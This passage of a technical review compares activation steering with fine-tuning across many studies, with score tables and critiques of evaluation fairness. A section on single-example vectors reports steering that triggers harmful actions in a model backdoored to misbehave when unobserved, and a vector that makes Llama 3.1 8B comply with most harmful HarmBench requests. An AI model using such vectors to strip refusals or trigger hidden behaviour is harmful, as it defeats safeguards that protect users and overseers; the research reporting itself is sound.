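| ReFT, rank 8, every layer | 0.04% | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 0.005% | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Constant vectors | 0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

Adila and colleagues report that a rank-8 adapter, which they describe as steering, comes within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. Because the adapter is trained and depends on the input, this result doesn't show how well steering vectors in the usual sense work, especially not differences in means.

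The constant vectors are the fairer test of a fixed vector, and they did fairly well, trailing full SFT by 2.6 to 4.7 points on these models and by 1.7 on Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the shortfall came from tasks that require calculation. On GSM8K, they were 3.6 to 5.4 points behind on three of the four models and level on Qwen. On ListOps, which requires computing results such as the maximum of a list inside another list, they trailed SFT by 11.8 points on Qwen. The rank-8 adapter reduced that gap to 3.1 points, but the rank-1 adapter increased it to 13.5, so making the edit depend on the input helped there only when the edit could use several directions.

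There are three reasons to be careful with these numbers. The comparison with SFT includes no scores for the untrained models, so a small gap might mean that the adapter learned as much as SFT or that neither had much to learn. On Winogrande, which has two options per question, the fully fine-tuned Gemma model scored 51.4%, which an adapter could nearly match by guessing. Winogrande results for Llama 3.2 1B were also erratic: 57.6% with constant vectors, 52.0% with a rank-1 adapter, 60.1% at rank 8 and 52.4% at rank 64. Differences of a few points on this task probably reflect luck in training.

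The experiments don't isolate the benefit of the site either. ReFT also edits the residual stream, and here it acted on every layer with as many parameters as the adapter. The adapter's lead over ReFT in the table must therefore come from something other than the site, perhaps from dropping ReFT's requirement that its directions be orthogonal. The lead disappeared on open-ended instructions. Llama 3.1 8B won 11.0% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo with the linear adapter, 10.96% with ReFT on every layer and 11.49% with full SFT, with standard errors of about half a point. With ReFT on only four layers and at a lower rank, it won 9.5%.

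Reinforcement learning gave a clearer gain over the untrained model. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 10.2% of GSM8K problems before training, 84.3% after training with the linear adapter, and 81.5% after training with LoRA. An edit to activations can evidently produce a large training gain, as long as it can vary with the input.

### What each change can do that the other cannot

Adila and colleagues also show that fine-tuning an MLP and steering after the block have different limits. They hold the MLP's features F(x) fixed and allow fine-tuning to change only how the MLP uses them. For example, if x is a single number and F(x) = ReLU(x), the block outputs x + ReLU(x), which is 2 for an input of 1 and −1 for an input of −1.

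Fine-tuning can produce x + a·ReLU(x) for any a. Linear steering after the block can produce b·(x + ReLU(x)) for any b. The table shows what happens with different targets for the two outputs.

| Target outputs | Fine-tuning | Linear steering | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | Yes, a = 2 | No | Yes |
| 4 and −2 | No | Yes, b = 2 | Yes |
| 3 and −2 | No | No | Yes, a = 0.5 and b = 2 |

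Fine-tuning cannot change the second output, because ReLU(−1) = 0 and x bypasses the MLP. Linear steering can change it, but only by multiplying both outputs by the same number. Adding a constant of 1 to both outputs changes them from 2 and −1 to 3 and 0, which neither fine-tuning nor linear steering can do in this example.

The proof covers one block with fixed features, so it doesn't show that a fully fine-tuned model has these limits. Full SFT also changes the features, the attention and the earlier layers, any of which could alter the part that bypasses this MLP.

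If the two kinds of change complement each other, training both should beat either one alone. Adila and colleagues found that naively training both brought little benefit, because the adapter and a LoRA learned nearly the same directions. They then forced the adapter's outputs to be orthogonal to LoRA's and report gains of up to 3.8 points over the separate methods. On BoolQ with Llama 3.2 1B, the combination scored 88.5%, compared with 84.7% for a rank-8 LoRA. But a rank-16 LoRA, with only slightly more parameters than the combination, reached 88.4%. Across nine model-task pairs, the combination was best in three and tied for best in two, and it never led the next best method by more than 0.6 points. The theoretical advantage of combining them seems to make little difference in practice, at least on these tasks.

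### Training a better constant vector

The remaining choice is how to fit the vector. An early method, BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation), came from Cao and colleagues in 2024. It uses two answers to the same instruction, y₊ with the target behaviour and y₋ without it. Let p be the original model's probability for an answer and p_v the probability under steering. BiPO computes

gain = log [p_v(y₊) / p(y₊)] − log [p_v(y₋) / p(y₋)]

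loss = −log σ(0.1·d·gain)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The number d is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and also sets the steering strength. When d is negative, training subtracts the vector and rewards the answer without the behaviour, as in the Gemini team's BiDPO.

The objective used to train a steering vector matters a great deal, and gradient descent alone does not make a vector effective. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested BiPO, which trains vectors by gradient descent, on the four combinations of Gemma 2 model and layer from the original AxBench benchmark. The BiPO vectors averaged 0.19, below the 0.24 of a plain difference in means.

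Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that BiPO holds the steered model too close to the original one. As a made-up example, suppose a user asks for help with a program. The ordinary answer has a log-probability of −100, and an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge has −200. Training moves these to −110 and −170, which narrows the gap by 40. With d = 1 and a scaling factor of 0.1, the loss is −log σ(4), or about 0.02. The loss can barely fall any further, yet the ordinary answer is still e⁶⁰ times as probable as the one with the bridge.

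Their alternative, RePS (reference-free preference steering), scores the steered model's probabilities directly:

score = b·log p_v(y₊)/n₊ − log p_v(y₋)/n₋

loss = −log σ(score)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. The factor b is the original model's log-probability for y₋ minus that for y₊, or 1 if that difference is less than 1. It gives more weight to answers to which the original model assigns low probability. In the example b is 100, and if both answers have 100 tokens, the score after the same amount of training is 100·(−1.7) + 1.1 = −168.9. The loss is also about 169, so the training signal remains strong.

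When the score is this negative, the loss is nearly the score with its sign reversed. RePS then amounts to the ordinary fine-tuning objective on y₊ with a weight of 100, plus a small penalty on y₋. That may be why it improves much more on BiPO than on ordinary training.

RePS also trains for removal of the concept, but not by subtracting the vector. Where the activation h has a positive component along v, it takes out exactly that component:

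h → h − (h·v/‖v‖²)·v

One part of the loss removes any positive component along the steering vector v, leaves other activations unchanged, and rewards the original answer. With v = (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), while (−2, 1) stays the same. The total loss is the sum of the two parts. Wu, Yu and colleagues also vary the steering strength at random during training, which made training more stable for every objective they tried it with.

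They compared three objectives on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using a steering vector at one layer and rank-4 LoRA and LoReFT at four layers. They tuned the strength of the vector, LoRA and LoReFT for each concept, as AxBench does for steering. The table gives the overall AxBench scores out of 2, averaged over two layers for the 2B and 9B models.

| Form and objective | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
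|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Constant vector, BiPO | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Constant vector, ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Constant vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, ordinary training | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

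On the 2B model, the constant vector did worse than both input-dependent methods, LoRA and LoReFT. On the 9B model it beat LoRA and matched LoReFT, and on the two larger models it beat both by a wide margin. A task such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer requires roughly the same change to the model's activations each time, which a constant vector can provide.

The larger models differed from the smaller ones in more than size, so these results don't establish that fixed vectors overtake fine-tuning as models grow. The larger models came from a newer family, and Wu, Yu and colleagues tested them on 100 concepts instead of 500, with answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. They call LoReFT's failure almost catastrophic and say that a longer search for settings might have helped both LoReFT and LoRA. LoReFT acts only on the prompt tokens, so its influence may also have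 faded over the longer answers, while the steering vector kept acting on every new token. The comparison doesn't include full SFT. Even the best vector scored well below prompting on every model except the smallest.

The results make it harder to justify the part of RePS that trains for removal. Wu, Yu and colleagues applied the trained vectors with a negative strength to keep a concept out of answers to prompts that invited it. On the 2B and 9B models, vectors from ordinary training, which doesn't train for removal, did slightly better than RePS vectors at all four layers. RePS was ahead only on the larger models, by 1.04 to 0.91 on the 12B and 1.03 to 0.94 on the 27B.

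Hewitt argues for finding steering vectors by gradient descent rather than averaging, citing BiPO, RePS and *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, a companion note to the experiments on linearity. Hewitt adds that trained vectors preserve text quality and interfere less with other behaviours. The AxBench scores support the case for RePS but not for BiPO. Gradient descent has one clear advantage in principle, because a developer can include side effects in the training objective, as Hewitt does by penalising changes to the model's predictions.

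### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. The edit combined the options, since its direction came from averaging but its effect depended on the input. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, tripled.

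Takehi and colleagues present this as a language model reading and rewriting weights natively. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra improved Qwen by writing Python programs, though it did read raw weights in some of the other experiments. Those programs did something close to the standard steering recipe.

The small Qwen model often gets stuck repeating the same lines. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reports that 93% of its MATH-500 answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra's repair had three steps:

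1. Write four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. Compute an ordinary difference in means from them and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction u for looping.
2. Look at W_d, the output matrix of the MLP, in layers 15 and 19. The MLP's output is a sum of the columns of W_d, each multiplied by one entry of m. In each layer, pick the 64 columns that write most along u on looping text.
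3. From each of these columns w, subtract 6·(u·w)·u.

Subtracting (u·w)·u once would remove the column's contribution to looping, so subtracting it six times reverses the contribution and makes it five times as large. A column that used to add 0.2 along u per unit of activity now adds −1. At a token where its entry of m is 3, its contribution goes from 0.6 to −3, and where the entry is 0, its contribution stays at 0.

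All the edited columns move along the same direction u, so the edit as a whole adds

(a·m)·u

to the residual stream, where a holds one number for each column and is zero for the columns Astra left alone. This is a rank-1 LoRA in form. It is also a case of the term (ΔW_d)·m, which steering before the MLP lacks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, describe it as context-dependent activation steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They point out that the prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem, though not how to fix it.

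In Astra's trials on training problems, the unedited model solved about 9%. Removing u from every column in the two layers raised this to 33%, and subtracting three times as much raised it to 48%. The final version, with 64 columns per layer, reached 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%, so the averaged direction mattered.

Astra took about eight hours to choose the columns and strengths. Barry chose them with a linear program instead, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The program finds the smallest a, by sum of absolute values, that makes a·m clearly negative on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones. This took about a minute and needed only eight columns per layer. The table gives Barry's results, including those for a version whose direction came from the model's own looping and productive answers instead of Astra's texts.

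| Version | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | None |
| Edit by Astra | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from the model's answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

Wang and colleagues improved the edit in a different way, by training the vector that sets the strength and keeping the direction fixed. They also found that directions derived from Astra's short synthetic texts worked substantially better than directions derived from Qwen's real answers. In Barry's version, the synthetic texts were only about four points better on the maths tests and no better on IFEval, perhaps because the linear program chose new strengths to suit each direction.

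Four pairs of examples were enough to find a useful direction here, even though differences in means performed poorly on AxBench. The pairs closely matched each other, looping is a single fault that appears in many contexts, and the strength could rise when the model began to loop. The adjustable strength may not have been essential, since Barry also states that a steering vector does the same job as the edit.

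Qwen could already solve many of the problems when it didn't get stuck in a loop, so it didn't need to learn any maths to improve. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops, it found no edit that made a meaningful difference to the model's maths.

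## When does steering match or beat fine-tuning?

Steering has matched or beaten LoRA in several studies. In most, the researchers tuned steering carefully but ran LoRA at one fixed setting or reused an older LoRA score, so part of steering's lead may come from the unequal comparison. Steering has a clearer advantage when a developer has almost no training data or wants a change to apply only some of the time.

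### SAE directions with better labels

On AxBench, SAE steering averaged 0.17 with the 9B Gemma model and LoRA averaged 0.59. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs can do much better with carefully chosen and labelled directions. They replaced the automatic labels in AxBench with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each of 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, they took these steps:

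1. Run the Gemma model on the posts, and record the share of each post's tokens on which each SAE direction is active.
2. Treat each direction as a detector for each tag. A direction might predict "baseball" whenever it is active on more than 10% of a post's tokens. Try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the best one.
3. Score every detector against the users' own tags.
4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and directions with little influence on the model's output, then keep the 50 best pairs of direction and tag.

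The score in step 3 is a modified version of F1, a standard measure of how well a detector works:

score = 2·TP / (2·TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the detector finds, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of false alarms. Ordinary F1 has c = 1. With Jørgensen and Hansen's settings, c is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts. A detector that finds 60 of 100 tagged posts and raises 5 false alarms would score 0.73 on ordinary F1, but 0.57 with c = 10. The procedure therefore favours directions that are rarely active on unrelated text.

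Jørgensen and Hansen steered by holding a direction's activity at a fixed value on every token. This is nearly the same as adding a constant vector, because a direction is usually inactive. They tried 20 strengths for each pair, choosing the strength on one set of instructions and measuring the score on another. AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, so this individual tuning probably doesn't explain much of the gain, though Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a change from AxBench.

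With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as high as LoRA had on AxBench. Some of the improvement came from better selection, because the selected directions steered better than random ones even with their original labels. Prompting still scored higher overall, mostly because of fluency and relevance, since it and SAE steering were nearly level on whether the concept appeared.

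However, Jørgensen and Hansen did not train a LoRA on the new tags. They took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different and often more obscure concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with the old labels, probably because the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might have scored higher with the new tags for the same reason.

Needing supervision also removes much of the appeal of SAEs, which learn their directions without labels. This procedure takes thousands of tagged posts to find out what those directions do. It also works only for concepts for which the SAE has a good direction, while a developer can train a LoRA on any concept with example answers. The procedure may not work on every model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs.

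### SKOP and LoRA on TruthfulQA

Luo and colleagues compared steering and LoRA more directly, by running both on the same tasks. Their method, SKOP, protects the model's attention to important tokens. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last column is the average score on the tests of instruction following, science, common sense and maths.

| Method | TruthfulQA, written answers | TruthfulQA, two options | General abilities |
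|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.1 | 72.0% | 59.6% |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 75.0% | 34.2% |
| CAA | 76.8 | 81.5% | 20.3% |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 84.4% | 26.6% |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 84.2% | 55.5% |

All three steering methods beat LoRA on both versions of TruthfulQA, but only SKOP also preserved general abilities better than LoRA did. CAA damaged those abilities more than LoRA. On the 9B Gemma model, the two-option scores were much closer: 83.9% for LoRA, 84.0% for CAA and 86.4% for SKOP, compared with 83.5% for the unmodified model.

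Luo and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. SKOP scored higher than LoRA on written answers at every size, and the LoRA-tuned model's general abilities declined steadily as the training set grew.

The Gemini team, by contrast, found that LoRA learned well from as few as 16 questions. But the Gemini figures are for multiple-choice questions, while Luo and colleagues varied the training set only for written answers. Gemini 1.5 may also learn more from each example than an 8-billion-parameter model.

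The LoRA settings differed too. The Gemini team applied rank-1 LoRA to every layer, checked the model every 50 training steps, and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate questions. Choosing the version this way limits overfitting, where a model learns its training examples at the expense of performance elsewhere. Luo and colleagues applied rank-16 LoRA to only the query and key matrices, and state that this isn't an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned model steadily lost ability with more data, which looks like overfitting. A lower learning rate or earlier stopping might have reduced it.

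Luo and colleagues' choice of matrices may also have made LoRA more harmful than usual. Their LoRA could act only by changing attention, and they attribute much of the damage from query steering to changes in attention. A LoRA that also changed the value matrices or the multilayer perceptrons could have learned the task in other ways.

### Eight vectors for social bias

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering beat fine-tuning in 12 of 17 tests of social bias with Mistral 7B on the BBQ benchmark. A typical question describes a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks who forgot about it. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the text. Other questions contain enough information for a definite answer.

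For each of eight kinds of bias, including age, race and religion, Siddique and colleagues computed a vector from 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in the answer letter, and one of the two letters marked a less stereotyped answer. Each vector was the first principal component of the differences between paired prompts, though the researchers note that a difference in means has a similar effect. They also trained a rank-16 LoRA on the same data. The table averages their results over the kinds of bias in each test.

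| Test | No intervention | Prompting | LoRA | Steering | Steering beat LoRA in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 | 7 of 8 |
| CLEAR-Bias | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 5 of 6 |
| StereoSet | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 | 0 of 3 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 | – |

CLEAR-Bias uses adversarial prompts to provoke stereotyped answers. StereoSet measures the probabilities the model assigns to stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences, and combines this with a measure of general language ability.

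Most of steering's wins on BBQ are too large to be chance, because each test had 600 questions and steering usually led by more than six points. But the LoRA run looks poor. It gained only 6.2 points on the kind of question it was trained on, and its MMLU score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Siddique and colleagues tried different layers and strengths for steering on separate validation questions, but trained LoRA for three passes at one learning rate. They also conclude that LoRA overfitted.

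The prompting baseline only asked the model to be fair and avoid stereotypes, yet this cut its MMLU score by 16 points. A single sentence can't have removed that much knowledge, so the prompt probably changed how the model presented its answers or how willing it was to commit to one. The drop under LoRA could partly have the same cause.

A vector could also raise the BBQ score on ambiguous questions by making the model choose "can't answer" more often, without making it less prejudiced. The transfer to CLEAR-Bias suggests that steering did more than this, but on StereoSet, which has no such option, steering gained one point and LoRA gained nearly nine.

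### Adjusting a model or teaching it something new

Research on image and video models suggests that the type of training matters. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether steering vectors or a LoRA of the same size could give the original models the same improvement as reinforcement learning. On three of four models, there was no detectable difference between the two. On the fourth, the LoRA reproduced 70% of the improvement and the vectors 112%, so the steered model did better than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

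Steering was weaker when supervised fine-tuning had taught a model something new. For six fictional people that a model had learned to draw, steering vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA of the same size recovered more.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly made these models use existing abilities more often, while drawing an unfamiliar face requires new information. This distinction would also fit GPT-6 Astra's edit, which stopped a small Qwen model from looping but did not teach it any maths. The distinction is less certain for language models in general, because Adila and colleagues came within a point of full SFT by training input-dependent adapters on activations.

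### Vectors from a single example

A model may behave badly only on rare inputs that nobody has found yet. In that case, a developer has no bad answers to contrast with good ones and cannot compute a CAA vector. Dunefsky and Cohan proposed a way around this in 2025. They take one prompt x, choose a text y, and train a vector v by gradient descent to make y more or less likely:

to promote y: minimise −log P(y | x, v)

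to suppress y: minimise −log [1 − P(y | x, v)]

They tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt suggested that nobody was watching. Each vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of prompts where it had previously chosen the harmless one. Subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action on 83.4% of prompts where it had previously chosen the harmful one. The researchers who trained the model had tried CAA, but their vector caused harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it.

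The method also produced a vector, trained on a single harmful request, that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 93.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, instead of refusing them. Starting the model's answer with a compliant phrase got it to comply with only 30.0%, so the vector did more than make the model likely to begin with such a phrase.

The choice of example matters a great deal. In a test with 24 vectors on Gemma 2 2B, the best reached 96.9% compliance, but only three exceeded 70%, so a developer needs further prompts to find out which vector works. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) adapts the method to models that handle images, and adds a term to the training objective because one example may not be enough to find a good vector. *COLD-Steer* (2026) criticizes trained steering more broadly, including BiPO and ReFT, for needing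 many labelled examples to work on new inputs, as well as repeated passes through the data and tuning.

Dunefsky and Cohan compared their vectors with CAA and prefilled answers, but did not compare them with fine-tuning. Someone could also train a LoRA on one example, so these experiments show that steering can work with almost no data, but not that it beats fine-tuning when data is that scarce. The Gemini team's gain from a single question disappeared when Google updated the model.

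### How fair are the tests?

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) were among the first to argue that weak tests made steering look better than it was. They wanted tests to use open-ended answers, consider the model's probabilities as well as its text, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include a baseline.

In one of their examples, the model's answer depended on the format of the question. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked it to authorise a change to make its tone more formal. It authorised the change when given two options to choose from, but when asked without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

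Generated text alone can also hide a real effect of steering. When Pres and colleagues steered the same model towards myopia, its answer was still the "latter" of two offers, a better car in a year. But the word "immediate" was now equally likely, at 39%, so another random draw could have produced the opposite answer. Before steering, "immediate" had not been among the ten most likely words.

In their own test, Pres and colleagues measured the likelihood of prepared answers to 50 open-ended prompts. The myopia vector made both the unwanted and the wanted answers less likely. The sycophancy vector had almost no effect on whether the model preferred true or invented answers. They compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so their results don't directly show how steering compares with fine-tuning.

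Testing has improved since then. AxBench and its successors test written answers and include fine-tuning as a comparison, and several studies now measure side effects or compare steering with random directions. Xu and colleagues also use the model's probabilities in their preference and utility scores. Multiple-choice questions remain common, particularly in research on anti-steering, though they don't always favour steering over fine-tuning. In the SKOP experiments, CAA led LoRA by 21 points on written answers and by 6.5 points on two-option questions.

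Unequal tuning is harder to fix. Suppose a method scores 40, 55, 65 and 50 at four settings. A researcher who tries all four reports 65, while one who picks a setting in advance gets 52.5 on average, so two equally good methods can appear 12.5 points apart. Researchers usually tune steering rather than LoRA because changing alpha requires no retraining, while each new LoRA learning rate requires another training run. AxBench also favoured steering in this way, so unequal tuning can't explain why steering lost there.

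A fair test would give each method the same amount of tuning and set the same limit on how much of the model's abilities can be lost. Trained steering could make such a test easier to run. Bao and colleagues search once for learning rates and starting values at each layer, then learn each vector's strength together with its direction. A developer can reuse those settings for later vectors instead of tuning every strength separately.

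Model judges also make mistakes. In one answer that Jørgensen and Hansen collected, a model steered towards "spain" wrote its code comments in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept, which makes the answer's overall AxBench score zero. Such mistakes could lower scores for steering more than for prompting if steered models tend to express concepts indirectly. In a small trial, Danish students sometimes gave higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear bias for or against steering.

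A high rating doesn't always mean a useful answer, either. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards the concept of alcohol gave the correct translation and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 1.5 out of 2 because AxBench's scoring gives credit for including the concept even when it is irrelevant to the question.

The favourable studies of language models in this section used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, apart from the early Gemini results. Siddique and colleagues note that some abilities related to bias, such as correcting a prejudiced answer when asked, tend to appear only above about 22 billion parameters. In models that large, prompting would be a stronger alternative to steering. None of these studies shows how steering and fine-tuning compare on the leading models of late 2026.

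### Practical differences

A developer may prefer steering for other reasons even when it is less effective. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare steering, fine-tuning and prompting on criteria such as data, computing cost and reversibility. They recommend changing the weights for lasting changes that should apply broadly, steering for temporary or context-dependent ones, and prompting for quick experiments.

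They based their ratings on published results rather than new experiments, and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They rate steering highly for leaving other behaviours unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with Ong and colleagues' finding that a typical vector changed more than 20 other behaviours. They also note that few studies compare steering with fine-tuning.

Steering with a difference in means requires contrasting prompts but no written demonstrations of good behaviour. This helps when a behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. Trained vectors lose part of this advantage, and SAEs require a large training run unless a suitable SAE already exists.

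**Storage.** The table estimates the space each method needs for Llama 2 7B, at two bytes per number.

| What the developer stores | Size |
|---|---|
| One steering vector | 8 kilobytes |
| A steering vector for each of 32 layers | 0.26 megabytes |
| LoRA, rank 8, four attention matrices per layer | 17 megabytes |
| A fully fine-tuned copy | about 13 gigabytes |

Steering needs far less storage than full fine-tuning. It also needs less than LoRA, but that difference matters mainly when storing thousands of versions, such as one for each user.

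A developer can change the steering strength for each request, or even partway through an answer. A LoRA adapter can also be switched off if the developer keeps it separate from the original weights, but changing what it has learned requires more training. Steering only some tokens can reduce side effects. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes two methods that act only on tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a learned boundary. They restored honesty about as well as steering every token, with much less damage to the model's abilities. The same direction kept working after the model was fine-tuned further, so a developer may not need a new vector after every update.

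Ostermann and colleagues warn that being able to change the steering while a model is in use makes it harder to establish what caused the model's behaviour and who is responsible for it. Steering also still tends to require custom code and manual tuning, while developers using LoRA can rely on standard software.

**Access to internals.** Steering requires changing activations whenever the model runs. Anyone with the model's weights can do this, and if the serving software doesn't support steering, they can add a constant vector to the biases. The Gemini team could steer a closed model because its members worked at Google, but an outside customer can't unless the provider offers steering. Fine-tuning doesn't require customers to have this access, because a provider can train the model on their examples without revealing its weights or activations.
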